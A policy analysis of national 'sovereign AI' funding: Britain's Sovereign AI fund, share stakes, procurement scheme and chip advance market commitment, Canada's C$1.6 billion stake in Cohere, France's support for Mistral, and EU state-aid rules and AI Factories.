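| Agon | Simulated battlefields for testing military AI | November | $70 million |

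Ineffable Intelligence is the closest of these to a frontier developer. Its founder, David Silver, used to lead reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind. Isomorphic Labs and CuspAI also build powerful models, but theirs are for chemistry and biology and could not replace a general-purpose assistant.

The October Budget gave Sovereign AI another £140 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) earmarks £60 million of this for direct investment. The other £80 million equals the increase in the purchasing scheme, from £100 million to £180 million.

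### What a small shareholding changes

As in South Korea's frontier project, buying shares instead of giving grants lets the public gain if a company succeeds. Shares also carry votes. A shareholder needs more than half of the votes to control a British company by choosing its directors, but more than a quarter is enough to block major changes such as rewriting its constitution.

The fund's holdings can be far smaller than either threshold. Fractile's November funding round valued the company at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026), so £10 million would have bought less than 0.2 per cent of it. The same sum would have bought about 3 per cent of Agon, which was worth $450 million.

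Suppose the fund pays £10 million for 10 per cent of a start-up. If the start-up fails, the taxpayer can lose the whole £10 million but owes nothing more. If the company issues no new shares and someone later buys it for £500 million, the taxpayer gets £50 million. A £10 million grant would return only tax in either case. The private shareholders also lose their money if the company fails, because the fund invests on market terms and doesn't cover their losses. The free GPU time works more like a grant, since the state bears its cost whether or not the company succeeds.

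In a March answer to parliament, Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, said that buying shares gives Britain a stake in important technologies and protects people from economic shocks (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The second reason is unconvincing at this scale. Even if all £640 million went into shares, that would be about £9 per person, and a tenfold return would still offer little protection.

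Market terms also make it harder to show that the fund is necessary. If private investors will buy at the same price, the company could probably have raised the money without the state. Fractile's other investors included CapitalG, Lightspeed and Redpoint, and its round of over £500 million would very likely have gone ahead without a few million pounds from the government. The fund replies that public money attracts private money, citing a programme by the agency Innovate UK in which £100 million of grants led to more than £1.25 billion of private investment. But some of those investors would have invested anyway, just as some Chinese firms would have rented their GPUs without a voucher. Wise told Tech.eu that investments of this size can change the course of a company, which is more plausible for a seed round than for Fractile.

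### Public contracts for start-ups

The purchasing scheme opened on 31 August 2026 with £100 million and four challenges, according to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). The challenges are to raise productivity in the National Health Service with AI, develop AI that works across military systems, make public computing more efficient, and find ways to test the security of AI agents. A department or agency works with the winners on each challenge, so the companies develop their products with a likely customer.

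Start-ups often lose public contracts to bigger companies because they can't show enough turnover or cash. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) describes how this scheme differs:

- Contracts range from £250,000 to £10 million, and most should be worth £1 million to £3 million.
- There are no minimum requirements for turnover, net assets or cash reserves.
- The company keeps the intellectual property it creates.
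- The government can pay in advance if a small company would otherwise run short of cash.

The scheme is open only to start-ups and small or medium-sized firms that are registered in the UK and do the work there. It pays for research, development and testing, but a company that succeeds still has to win a contract for wider use. This makes it closer to a research grant than to an ordinary purchase, except that a department has described a problem it wants solved and the company finds out whether its product solves it. If it does, the company can also tell others that it has a public-sector customer.

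On 2 December, the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) named the first two contract winners. Arondite, a defence technology company, gets £3.1 million to let the armed forces swap AI models from different suppliers without replacing the systems around them. Doubleword gets £2 million over 18 months to give the government access to leading open-weight models on British infrastructure, and aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. Together the two contracts use less than 3 per cent of the £180 million now available. Wraight's *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (2026) reports that a further round was due to open on 7 December.

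Neither Arondite nor Doubleword is using the money to train a foundation model, but their projects would have been more useful than most of the fund's investments when Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 in June 2026. Arondite's would have made it easier to change suppliers, and Doubleword's is close to the cheap hedge that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. Together the two projects cost £5.1 million, less than one of the fund's larger investments.

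Choosing Arondite is a weaker example of opening government to newcomers, because the Royal Navy and two other military formations already used its software. The company had also recently won a separate Navy contract worth several million pounds. The scheme's new rules matter most for companies that have never sold to the state.

### Buying chips in advance

DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published on 8 June, describes over £1.1 billion of public and private investment. The largest item is a £750 million supercomputer that will combine several types of chip. The government set aside £400 million of this for specialised chips and offered the first £150 million as an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product not yet on the market. The rest of the investment includes £120 million for hardware innovation, £80 million for skills, £18 million for hardware security and up to £150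 million from the state-owned British Business Bank for a private venture fund.

The promise was for inference chips, which run finished models. A start-up that designs one spends heavily before it can sell anything, and the chip may not work or nobody may buy it. The government can reduce the second risk.

Suppose a chip costs £60 million to develop and has a 50 per cent chance of working. If it works, there is a 50 per cent chance that private customers want it, which would bring in £200 million of profit before the development cost. The expected return is then

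0.5 × 0.5 × £200 million = £50 million

and investors refuse, because the chip costs more than that to develop. Now suppose the government promises an order that brings in £40 million of profit if the chip works. The expected return becomes

0.5 × (0.5 × £200 million + £40 million) = £70 million

and the project goes ahead. A £20 million grant would raise the expected return by the same amount, but the government would lose the grant whenever the chip failed. With the commitment, it pays only for a working chip, provided that the contract makes payment depend on delivery. The promise can also help the start-up raise money, since it can show investors a future sale.

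The commitment leaves the government with a different risk, which is that a chip may meet its specification but be slow by the time it arrives, or so unfamiliar that researchers avoid it. Britain's new supercomputer is not due to start until 2030, a long wait in this industry. India will face a similar problem if it buys five years of time on GPUs that become outdated.

The government planned to award the £150 million in the summer of 2026 but announced the result on 6 December. Fractile, OLIX and Lumai won contracts worth a total of £146.8 million, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). That averages £49 million per company, nearly five times the fund's usual maximum investment. Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* had noted that the plan did not require the chips to come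 from British companies, but all three winners are British.

The state is now both a shareholder and a customer of Fractile and OLIX. Its order makes its own shares more valuable, but its holdings are so small that the gain gives it little reason to buy bad chips. A bigger concern is that officials who have publicly backed a company may find it awkward to reject its product. Fractile had just raised over £500 million, so it almost certainly did not need the order to stay in business. Its investors may have expected some public orders, since the plan had been public since June, but they can't have based a £5 billion valuation mainly on a contract of this size.

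The United Kingdom will continue to depend on foreign suppliers in any case. The plan acknowledges that only a few places in the world can make the most advanced chips and that small firms have difficulty getting access to them, so a chip designed in Bristol may still have to be made abroad.

### Lumen Sovereign on Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI is a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,400 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, each combining a GPU with a conventional processor. Sovereign AI gives companies time on the machine. Doubleword has used it to run models, and the start-up Prima Mente is training biological models on it to study Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease.

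The project closest to a domestic frontier model is Lumen Sovereign, from the London start-up Cosine. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cosine presented it in June 2026 with eleven supporters, including BT, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest, BAE Systems and PwC. The supporters signed memorandums of understanding to help shape the model. These usually don't commit anyone to buy anything, so they are better evidence of interest than of demand. Still, they are a useful start for a small company, because banks and defence contractors can explain what they need before the model is finished.

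That month, Hazell (2026) wrote in *UK Sovereign AI* that Cosine was training the model on Isambard-AI and aimed to deliver it in late 2026. Hazell, who works for the centre that runs Isambard-AI, calls Lumen Sovereign a frontier coding model but gives neither its size nor any test results, so it cannot yet be compared with the leading models. A specialised coding model would not be a frontier model in the usual sense, however well it wrote software.

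The computing puts a rough limit on what Cosine could train from scratch. If it received the maximum of one million GPU-hours and the GPUs worked at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would do about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. That would be enough to train a model with about three-quarters as many active parameters as A.X K1 on the same number of tokens, with nothing left for experiments. Cosine could do much better by starting from a strong open-weight model and training it further on code. British banks would still get a model nobody could switch off, though Cosine would learn less about building one.

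### The largest award and a frontier training run

A million GPU-hours is equivalent to running all of Isambard-AI for less than eight days. Each South Korean contestant gets more than four times as many GPU-hours in half a year, on faster chips, and Sarvam's allocation in India was about 18 million.

The table compares British support with the training of Grok 4 in 2025 and with a frontier training run at the end of 2026, which would take about ten times as much computing as Grok 4 if the growth since 2020 has continued. The rows in pounds are calculated as if the whole sum were spent on GPUs at $1.64 an hour, the very low price of Sarvam's computing.

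| Resource | GPU-hours | Share of Grok 4's training | Share of a late-2026 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPU award | 1 million | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| £10 million cheque | 8 million | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Cheque and award together | 9 million | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 47 million | 13% | 1.4% |
| The full £640 million | 507 million | 144% | 15% |

Even if Sovereign AI spent all its money on one developer, it could pay for only about a seventh of a current frontier training run, with nothing left for staff or experiments. The cheque is too small to matter, whether measured in money or computing power. It is about 1.3 per cent of the billion dollars that the largest training runs were projected to cost by 2027, and would buy a slightly smaller share of the computing power for a frontier run, partly because leading developers have newer chips that do more work per dollar.

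The comparison is a little unfair to the fund, which expects private investors to provide most of the money. A company that raises £500 million, including £10 million from the state, has fifty times the state's contribution to spend. The fund also expects public computing capacity to increase twentyfold by 2030, with £250 million of cloud credits in addition. But if frontier training compute grew fivefold each year, it would increase 625-fold in four years.

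### Chips instead of frontier models

The sums are much better suited to chips and applications. A few million pounds can pay for useful government software, and £49 million is a substantial first order for a chip start-up. Critics object that this spending leaves the most important dependence in place. In SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*, Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting argues that open models and domestic hosting give a business considerable control over its operations, but that a strategic dependence remains if foreign companies control the most capable models.

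The government mostly accepts the premise. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) rejects trying either to outspend larger economies or to be self-sufficient in every part of AI. The fund wants to concentrate on areas where British companies could become indispensable to others, which it calls a "sovereign edge". These areas include new kinds of foundation model, but the fund looks for designs that don't need the budgets of the largest technology companies. Hazell reports that Oliver Ilott, a senior DSIT official, has said he wants Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy foreign models.

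The government's case therefore depends on leverage rather than scale. When the fund invested in OLIX, Narayan said, "Countries that build chips will build leverage" (*Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*). If American developers came to rely on British inference chips, the US government would have a reason to keep Britain supplied with models.

This could work, but it would take years and a lot of luck. The chip companies would have to compete with NVIDIA, sell in large numbers, and then stay British, though several prominent British chip firms already have foreign owners. Leverage through chips is also slow. If Washington cut off a model tomorrow, withholding next year's chips would not restore access, and it would hurt the British companies the policy was meant to help.

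The bet on unusual model designs could succeed sooner. Epoch AI argues that small labs rarely out-invent large ones, which makes this less likely but not impossible. A venture fund can accept long odds because one great success can pay for many failures, but a hospital that needs a model during a cut-off can't. Doubleword's £2 million contract is the safer investment for keeping a model available in a cut-off.

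## Canada and France, each with one leading developer

Britain has spread its money over many small investments. Canada and France each have one general-purpose developer far ahead of any other in the country, and their hopes rest largely on it. Canada's is Cohere, which Aidan Gomez and two co-founders started in Toronto in 2019. France's is Mistral, which three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers started in Paris in 2023. The Canadian government has put a lot of public money into Cohere. The French government has mostly helped Mistral as a small investor and a customer, and by promoting it very enthusiastically.

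### What the two firms sell

Cohere and Mistral offer their models over the internet and through private deployment, in which the customer runs a copy on machines it chooses. Cohere's models can run in a private cloud, on the customer's own hardware or on a network with no outside connection, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere*. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so some customers can run them privately without signing a contract.

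Private deployment keeps a bank's records or an army's plans inside the organisation. It also protects against a cut-off like the one in June 2026, because the customer holds its own copy of the model.

Private deployment costs more because the customer needs enough GPUs for its busiest hour, and they sit idle at night, whereas a large provider shares its machines among thousands of customers. It also isn't unique to Cohere and Mistral, since anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it privately, as Sarvam does in India. The two firms add engineers who make the model work with the customer's systems, a company to hold responsible when it doesn't, and a supplier that is neither American nor Chinese. A bank or a defence ministry may well pay for that, but it is a narrower advantage than the phrase "sovereign AI" suggests.

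### Canada's compute strategy

Canada started by funding computing, setting aside C$2 billion ($1.4 billion) in its 2024 budget. The government later divided this into up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million for private data-centre projects and up to C$300 million to help smaller firms pay for computing.

Cohere received the first award, of up to C$240 million, in December 2024. It had to spend the money on computing in a new Canadian data centre, and the government hoped this would persuade private investors to build the centre. At the GPU price South Korea's ministry estimated for its contest, C$240 million would rent about 2,800 B200s for a year, nearly three times as many as each remaining South Korean contestant gets. The award commits up to 12 per cent of the Canadian strategy's funding to one company.

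The data centre is in Cambridge, Ontario, which usefully puts the computing on Canadian territory, but an American company, CoreWeave, runs it. Part of the subsidy therefore passes through Cohere to CoreWeave and on to NVIDIA, which made the chips. The arrangement is also awkward for Cohere, whose selling point is independence from American cloud providers, because US law can require an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is abroad.

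The government was slower to become a customer. In August 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere on using AI in the public service, which committed it to exploring uses but not to buying anything. In September 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney chose Patrick Pichette, a former finance chief of Google, to run Digital Transformation Canada. This new agency will modernise public services and use federal purchasing to support Canadian technology companies.

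### From computing to shares

Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026 went beyond paying for computing by confirming that the government would take stakes in promising AI firms, and it included a C$500 million fund for this. On 29 October the government committed three times that amount to Cohere alone.

Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) describes a commercial investment of up to C$1.6 billion, which the government will pay in stages while Cohere reports on its progress. In return, Cohere has promised to:

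- create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030;
- commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030;
- keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters;
- fund research partnerships and opportunities for students, and continue to work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

The computing promise is slightly larger than the investment, so the government can say that all of its money will come back to Canada. But C$1.7 billion is only about $1.2 billion, enough for about 3 per cent of a one-gigawatt data centre, which Epoch AI estimates would cost $38 billion.

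The government hasn't published the size of its stake, but the reported figures are enough to estimate it. Cohere is seeking up to C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. *'Frontier fatalism': Cohere Series E targets C$7bn at a C$35.7bn value* (Dina, 2026) cites Bloomberg's figures of US$20.5 billion for the company before the new money and up to US$5 billion for the round. These add up to US$25.5 billion, or C$35.7 billion at the exchange rate of the time, so the C$35.7 billion valuation must include the new money. If the government buys ordinary shares at the same price as everyone else, C$1.6 billion would buy about 4.5 per cent of the company, or slightly more if the round falls short of its target.

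The stake is small, but BetaKit's *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026) calls it probably the largest federal equity investment ever in a single private technology company. The sum is also more than Britain has given its entire Sovereign AI Fund, including the purchasing scheme.

### Does Cohere need the money?

Adam Chambers, a Conservative member of parliament, asked which gap the government was filling by investing in Cohere, given that Canada has large pension funds and plenty of technology investors. McIntyre (2026), in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment*, reports that Chambers was withholding judgment until the government published the terms. Canada Development Investment Corporation, the state company that negotiated the deal, declined to disclose them.

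Cohere's earlier fundraising supports Chambers by showing that Canadian institutions could invest in the company without a special decision by the prime minister. In August 2025, Cohere raised $500 million in an oversubscribed round, according to PSP Investments' *Cohere raises $500M at $6.8B valuation*. PSP, which invests pension money for federal employees, was among the buyers. Weeks later, the state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada and another investor put in $100 million more, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025).

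The 2026 round, however, is about ten times as large, and the state's share is substantial. The German retailer Schwarz Group leads the round, but the $600 million it committed in April is about half of Canada's $1.14 billion. Private investors might have supplied Canada's share instead, at a lower price or with less attachment to Toronto. The terms aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether Canada got a better deal than the other investors or paid extra for the promises.

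Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, defends public stakes mainly as a way of keeping companies in the country. *Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026) discusses the policy alongside Taalas and Tenstorrent, two AI chip companies that Canada lost to foreign buyers or to the United States. Keeping companies in Canada is a better argument for public stakes than a shortage of capital, because an American investor has no reason to care where Cohere's engineers live, and know-how is one of the few spillovers a government can expect to keep in the country.

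### Aleph Alpha, a champion that stopped

Germany has already tried relying on one developer. Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, was for several years the country's best hope for a large language model of its own. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million of funding from German companies and a foundation linked to Schwarz, though much of this was research funding rather than equity investment. The state of Baden-Württemberg used the company's technology to build an assistant for its officials.

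In 2024 Aleph Alpha gave up competing to build large foundation models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was no longer enough of a business. The company turned to software that helps organisations use AI models, including those from other developers. It had customers and political goodwill, but American and Chinese models were improving much faster than it could improve its own.

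In April 2026 Aleph Alpha and Cohere announced that they would merge, and Schwarz promised $600 million for the combined company. Cohere had already raised about $1.6 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startups Cohere, Aleph Alpha to merge with $600M in new funding* (2026). The two companies signed a final agreement on 16 September. Cohere plans to have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, a research centre in Heidelberg and more than 1,000 employees. The deal still needed regulatory approval at signing, and Cohere was in the final steps of the purchase at the end of October, according to BetaKit's *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (2026).

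The companies present the deal as a transatlantic partnership, but the German news agency dpa calls it a de facto takeover by Cohere. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, still welcomed it and predicted that it would create a global AI champion. Germany keeps some influence through Schwarz, which wants to offer Cohere's models on its cloud service, STACKIT. Canada describes Cohere as its national champion, while Germany regards the company as partly its own. The promise to keep a Canadian headquarters doesn't prevent a second one in Berlin.

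Cohere's owners are now its founders, Canadian venture funds such as Inovia and Radical, Canadian pension investors, NVIDIA and Schwarz. The federal government is becoming an owner as it pays its instalments, and Aleph Alpha's owners should join them when the merger closes.

### How Mistral grew

Mistral raised almost all of its money from private investors.

| Date | Amount raised | Lead investor | Valuation |
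|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | Lightspeed (US) | About €240 million |
| December 2023 | €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz (US) | About $2 billion |
| June 2024 | €600 million, partly debt | General Catalyst (US) | €5.8 billion |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | ASML (Netherlands) | €11.7 billion |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | Samsung Electronics (South Korea) | Over €21 billion |

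None of the five lead investors is French. ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, paid €1.3 billion for about 11 per cent of the company in 2025.

Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, has been a minor investor in Mistral since the first round. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists it again among the participants in the 2026 round, without giving an amount, and names the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg as a new shareholder. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up, co-led the round. Public investors therefore have a larger role in Mistral than in 2023, but most of the new public money seems to be European rather than French.

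The French state has been more important as a customer. In January 2026 the Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement that gives the military and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models, on infrastructure that France controls. The ministry didn't publish the agreement's value. The agreement sets the terms for purchases, so the revenue depends on how much these bodies order. The government's digital directorate has also tested an assistant built on Mistral's models with thousands of civil servants. President Emmanuel Macron has promoted the company too, telling television viewers in February 2025 to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT.

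Private contracts have been at least as important. In 2025 the French shipping company CMA CGM agreed to spend €100 million with Mistral over five years, and Airbus, HSBC and BMW are customers too.

Mistral also wants to own more of the computing it uses and sells. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million from banks for a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, with about 13,800 NVIDIA GPUs. South Korea plans to buy fewer GPUs for its whole frontier project, though they will be newer. Mistral is also investing in a €1.2 billion data-centre project in Sweden. If Mistral can't find enough customers for the French site, its lenders and shareholders take the loss, whereas the government would carry much of that risk under India's new tender.

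### The €109 billion

France's best-known AI investment figure, the €109 billion that Macron announced at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, consists almost entirely of pledges by companies and foreign investors to build data centres in France over the coming years. The United Arab Emirates pledged €30 billion to €50 billion and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield €20 billion, together roughly half of the total or more. The Emirati money comes largely from state-backed investors, so although reports often call the whole sum private, this part is private only in the sense that French taxpayers don't provide it.

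The French state had set aside about €2.5 billion of its own money for AI under its France 2030 investment plan, spread over research, training, computing and companies. The headline figure is more than forty times as large. Bpifrance separately said it would invest up to €10 billion in AI by 2029, but this target covered the whole industry, and a public bank expects to recover what it invests or lends.

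The French state mostly offered data-centre investors land and electricity. It identified 35 sites where they could build quickly and promised faster connections to a grid that runs largely on nuclear power. This is a clever form of light support because it costs the treasury little and helps every company that needs computing. But American developers can rent capacity in these data centres as easily as Mistral can, and they can probably rent more of it.

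Mistral has a direct part in one project, a planned campus near Paris that could eventually use 1.4 gigawatts. It joined Bpifrance, NVIDIA and the Emirati fund MGX in the plan in May 2025. The first phase should cost €8.5 billion, more than Mistral has ever raised, and should open in 2028.

### Revenue and models

The two companies have ended up remarkably similar in size.

| | Cohere | Mistral |
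|---|---|---|
| Latest round | Up to C$7 billion (€4.7 billion) | €3 billion |
| Valuation | C$35.7 billion (€23.9 billion) | Over €21 billion |
| Customers | 300 | More than 125 large companies |
| Own government's part in the round | Up to C$1.6 billion | Bpifrance, amount unpublished |

Cohere says that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions and contracts, grew by more than 165 per cent in the year to September 2026. Earlier reports put its annualised revenue at about $100 million in May 2025 and $240 million at the end of that year. Growth of 165 per cent from a starting point between those figures would bring it to roughly $265 million to $640 million in September 2026. Cohere's investors are therefore paying at least 40 times its annual revenue. Mistral's annualised revenue passed $400 million in February 2026, up from about $20 million a year before,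 and the company hoped to exceed €1 billion during 2026.

Some of this revenue comes from companies that also own shares in the developer. ASML is both a customer of Mistral and an investor in it, and Bell Canada buys from Cohere and invests in it through its venture arm. Such customers may have invested because they like the product, but they may also buy it partly to protect their investment. Their purchases are therefore weaker evidence of demand than sales to companies with no stake.

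Neither Mistral's nor Cohere's models are at the frontier. Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, is an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 675 billion parameters, of which about 41 billion are active at a time. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,000 H200 GPUs. Mistral's newer general-purpose models include Mistral Medium 3.5. Cohere designs its Command models more for economy. Command A, from March 2025, has 111 billion parameters and can run on two GPUs, which matters to customers that have to buy their own hardware.

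Motif, a start-up with a small research staff, scored 47 points on the Intelligence Index with Motif 3, its entry in the South Korean contest. The South Korean science ministry called Motif 3 the best model from outside the United States and China in August 2026. If the ministry was right, every model from Mistral and Cohere scored below 47.

That is an embarrassing result for two companies worth more than €20 billion each. The index doesn't measure how well a model searches a bank's documents or whether it can run in a sealed network, which is what Cohere's customers pay for. Both companies also raised their largest funding rounds after the comparison. But both say they intend to compete at the frontier, though on current evidence they compete successfully on values but not on scale. Gomez told dpa that Cohere wants to keep up with the best, and Mistral promised in its funding announcement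 to make open-weight AI "the technology frontier".

### The case for a national champion

Supporters of a national champion argue first that a country with limited money should concentrate it on one developer. Training a model is a fixed cost, so if four developers each train one, the country pays that cost four times and gets four weaker models. Each developer also has to find its own data, engineers and customers.

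This is true, but the gain is modest. On the assumptions behind the earlier estimate of China's lag, giving one developer the computing of four is worth about four months of progress at the frontier. That would matter in a close race, but Canada isn't in one. At the rate Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, Canada's C$1.6 billion would last about ten days, Mistral's €3 billion about a month, and Cohere's entire round, if it reaches its target, about a month and a half. Both companies have also already drawn most of their country's private AI investment, and they are still well behind.

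Concentration works better for the rest of the business. Private deployment takes salespeople, security certificates and engineers who visit the customer, and one company with 1,000 employees can provide these more easily than four companies with 250 each. Cohere's purchase of Aleph Alpha makes sense for this reason, even though Aleph Alpha no longer had a competitive foundation model.

The second argument is that a government can be a dependable customer, whose orders let the company borrow, hire and plan. France is the better test, since its defence agreement came before Mistral's largest equity round and its data-centre loan. The agreement probably reassured investors, because a company that meets the army's security requirements can cite that when raising money. But Mistral was already valued at €11.7 billion, and its known private contracts are large enough to explain much of its growth.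 Aleph Alpha also had public customers, but they weren't enough to keep it training large models.

A government can also be a dependable customer without choosing a champion. It can publish what it needs, such as a model that runs on its own machines and that no foreign government can disable, and buy from whoever meets the requirement. Mistral would probably win many such contracts in France, and if it couldn't, the government would learn something useful.

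### What depending on one firm costs

Together, the computing award and the share purchase commit up to C$1.84 billion of Canadian public money to Cohere, almost as much as the country's whole compute strategy. If Cohere changes direction as Aleph Alpha did, Canada will own part of a software company and have no domestic frontier effort. The instalments reduce this risk somewhat, since the government can presumably stop paying. But the published conditions concern jobs, computing and headquarters, and none requires Cohere to keep training foundation models or to reach any level of performance. South Korea's contest has many faults, but it tests the models.

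A government that has invested this much may also find it hard to be an impartial customer. Lucy Hargreaves of the advocacy group Build Canada describes Ottawa as becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator" of the same companies. Pichette, for example, sat on Cohere's board until he took the government job, and in November 2025 he urged Ottawa to make the company a national champion. In *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere* (McIntyre, 2026), he says he has cut his ties with Cohere, that his investments through Inovia will go into a blind trust, and that another official will handle decisions about the company. He also acknowledges that he knew about the investment talks before he joined the government.

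These precautions are reasonable, and nothing suggests that Pichette broke a rule. But a country with one leading AI company has few senior people who understand the industry and have no connection to it, and the precautions can't solve that wider problem. France has had the same difficulty. Cédric O, its digital minister until 2022, became a Mistral adviser and shareholder, and argued publicly for lighter European rules on foundation models.

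It is harder to tell whether a champion weakens its domestic rivals, because neither country had many to begin with. Mistral hasn't prevented other French companies from raising money. AMI Labs, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun founded in Paris to develop a different kind of model, raised about $1 billion in March 2026. The French state's light involvement probably helped, since investors didn't have to back a rival to a company with a billion euros of public money.

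Canada is more worrying in this respect. According to BetaKit, the Cohere investment is nearly as large as the sum the government recently promised to all of Canadian venture capital. A rival founder in Toronto now faces the same disadvantage that a South Korean start-up outside the frontier project would. *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, expects the state to play a larger role in creating champions. Solomon has said that Cohere won't be the last investment. This objection will be much weaker if later investments go to Cohere's competitors.

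South Korea shows the risk of choosing a national champion early. Motif, which developed the country's best-scoring model of August 2026, was not among the five teams that the ministry first selected in 2025. If the government had picked one champion that year, it would almost certainly have chosen one of the large business groups, and Motif's model might not exist.

### Can a champion be sold?

Canada has lost a favoured AI company before. Element AI, a Montreal start-up whose investors included the federal development bank, raised about $257 million and sold itself to the American software company ServiceNow in 2020, reportedly for less than it had raised. Public shareholders got some of their money back.

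A 4.5 per cent stake wouldn't be enough to stop a similar sale of Cohere. Under Canada's federal company law, a merger generally needs two-thirds of the votes, so the government could vote against it and lose. It may have negotiated a special right to block a sale, but it hasn't said so. Leslyn Lewis, the Conservative critic for AI, has asked what happens if someone buys Cohere or if it fails to keep its promises, but the published terms don't specify this. The government also loses the power to withhold instalments once it has paid them all.

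Both countries have a stronger defence that costs nothing and doesn't require the government to own shares. Canada can review foreign investments on national security grounds and block them, and France can refuse foreign takeovers in sensitive industries, including AI. Blocking a sale is politically harder if the company would otherwise go bankrupt. The government would then have to let it fail, find a domestic buyer or rescue it with public money, and a rescue would go far beyond light support.

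Customers are better protected than shareholders. If an American company bought either firm, organisations could still run the weights Mistral has already published, and Cohere's private customers could keep using their copies for as long as their licences allowed. But the models would gradually fall behind without updates, and the buyer could move the engineers abroad.

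## The European Union's shared supercomputers and funding rules

Canada's government could put C$1.6 billion into Cohere on terms it negotiated in private. A government in the European Union (EU) would have needed permission from the European Commission, the EU's executive, unless it invested on the same terms as private shareholders. This rule is a large part of why European public money tends to go to supercomputers that many developers share.

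### What the treaty allows

The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans most state aid, meaning help from public funds that favours particular firms, may distort competition and affects trade between member countries. A government that wants an exception usually has to notify the Commission and wait for approval. A firm that receives illegal aid must repay it with interest.

A government that invests or buys on market terms isn't giving aid, because the firm gains nothing it couldn't get from a private investor or customer. A public bank like Bpifrance can therefore buy shares in Mistral alongside private funds.

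Research aid needs no individual approval if it stays within a block exemption. Under the 2023 version, a government can pay a large firm up to half the cost of industrial research, or a quarter of the cost of experimental development, which is closer to a finished product. Smaller firms can get more. But the exemption is capped at €35 million per project for industrial research and €25 million for experimental development, which are small sums compared with a billion-dollar training run. The rules are more generous for shared facilities. A government can pay half the cost of research infrastructure, again up to €35 million, if the facility is open to several users on transparent and equal terms.

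For larger sums, governments can set up an "important project of common European interest". EU rules normally require at least four countries to take part, and the benefits must spread well beyond the firms that get the money. The aid can cover only the gap between what the project costs and what it can earn. In December 2023 the Commission approved one for cloud software, with up to €1.2 billion from seven countries for 19 companies. These projects take a long time to set up because several governments and the Commission have to agree.

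The last route is to let an EU body choose the recipients, since money counts as state aid only if a state was responsible for granting it. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, relies on this principle for its planned "AI gigafactories". A country commits money to a site on its territory but takes no part in evaluating the bids. EuroHPC JU warned governments against limiting their commitments to single-country projects, because such limits could give them some control over which consortia they finance. The separation isn't perfect, since participating countries sit on the board that formally makes the award, but it makes it hard for a government to steer the money to a national champion.

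### The AI Factories

EuroHPC JU's first AI programme is a network of 19 AI Factories in 16 countries. These are supercomputing centres with AI hardware and staff who help companies use it. Another 13 smaller "antennas" extend their services to other places. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the investment at €2.6 billion, or less than €140 million per factory.

Researchers, public bodies and companies in participating countries can apply for time on the machines. Start-ups and small firms get free time for innovation projects, with three levels of allocation: up to 5,000 GPU-hours for beginners, up to 50,000 for more experienced users, and more after a fuller review. An allocation of 50,000 GPU-hours is plenty for fine-tuning a model or testing an idea, but not enough to train a large model. On H100-class chips, it would cover about a tenth of the training of Sarvam's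 larger model in India.

The factories grew out of a network built for science, which limits them in ways more chips wouldn't fix. A research centre gives each project a fixed number of hours and an end date. This suits a climate simulation, but a company with customers needs machines that answer requests around the clock. Having to apply for more time after a failed training run is also a serious handicap in a field where a few months matter. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that national AI labs have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers but little risk capital or skill in developing products, and that this results in publicly funded models that few people use.

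### Contests for European models

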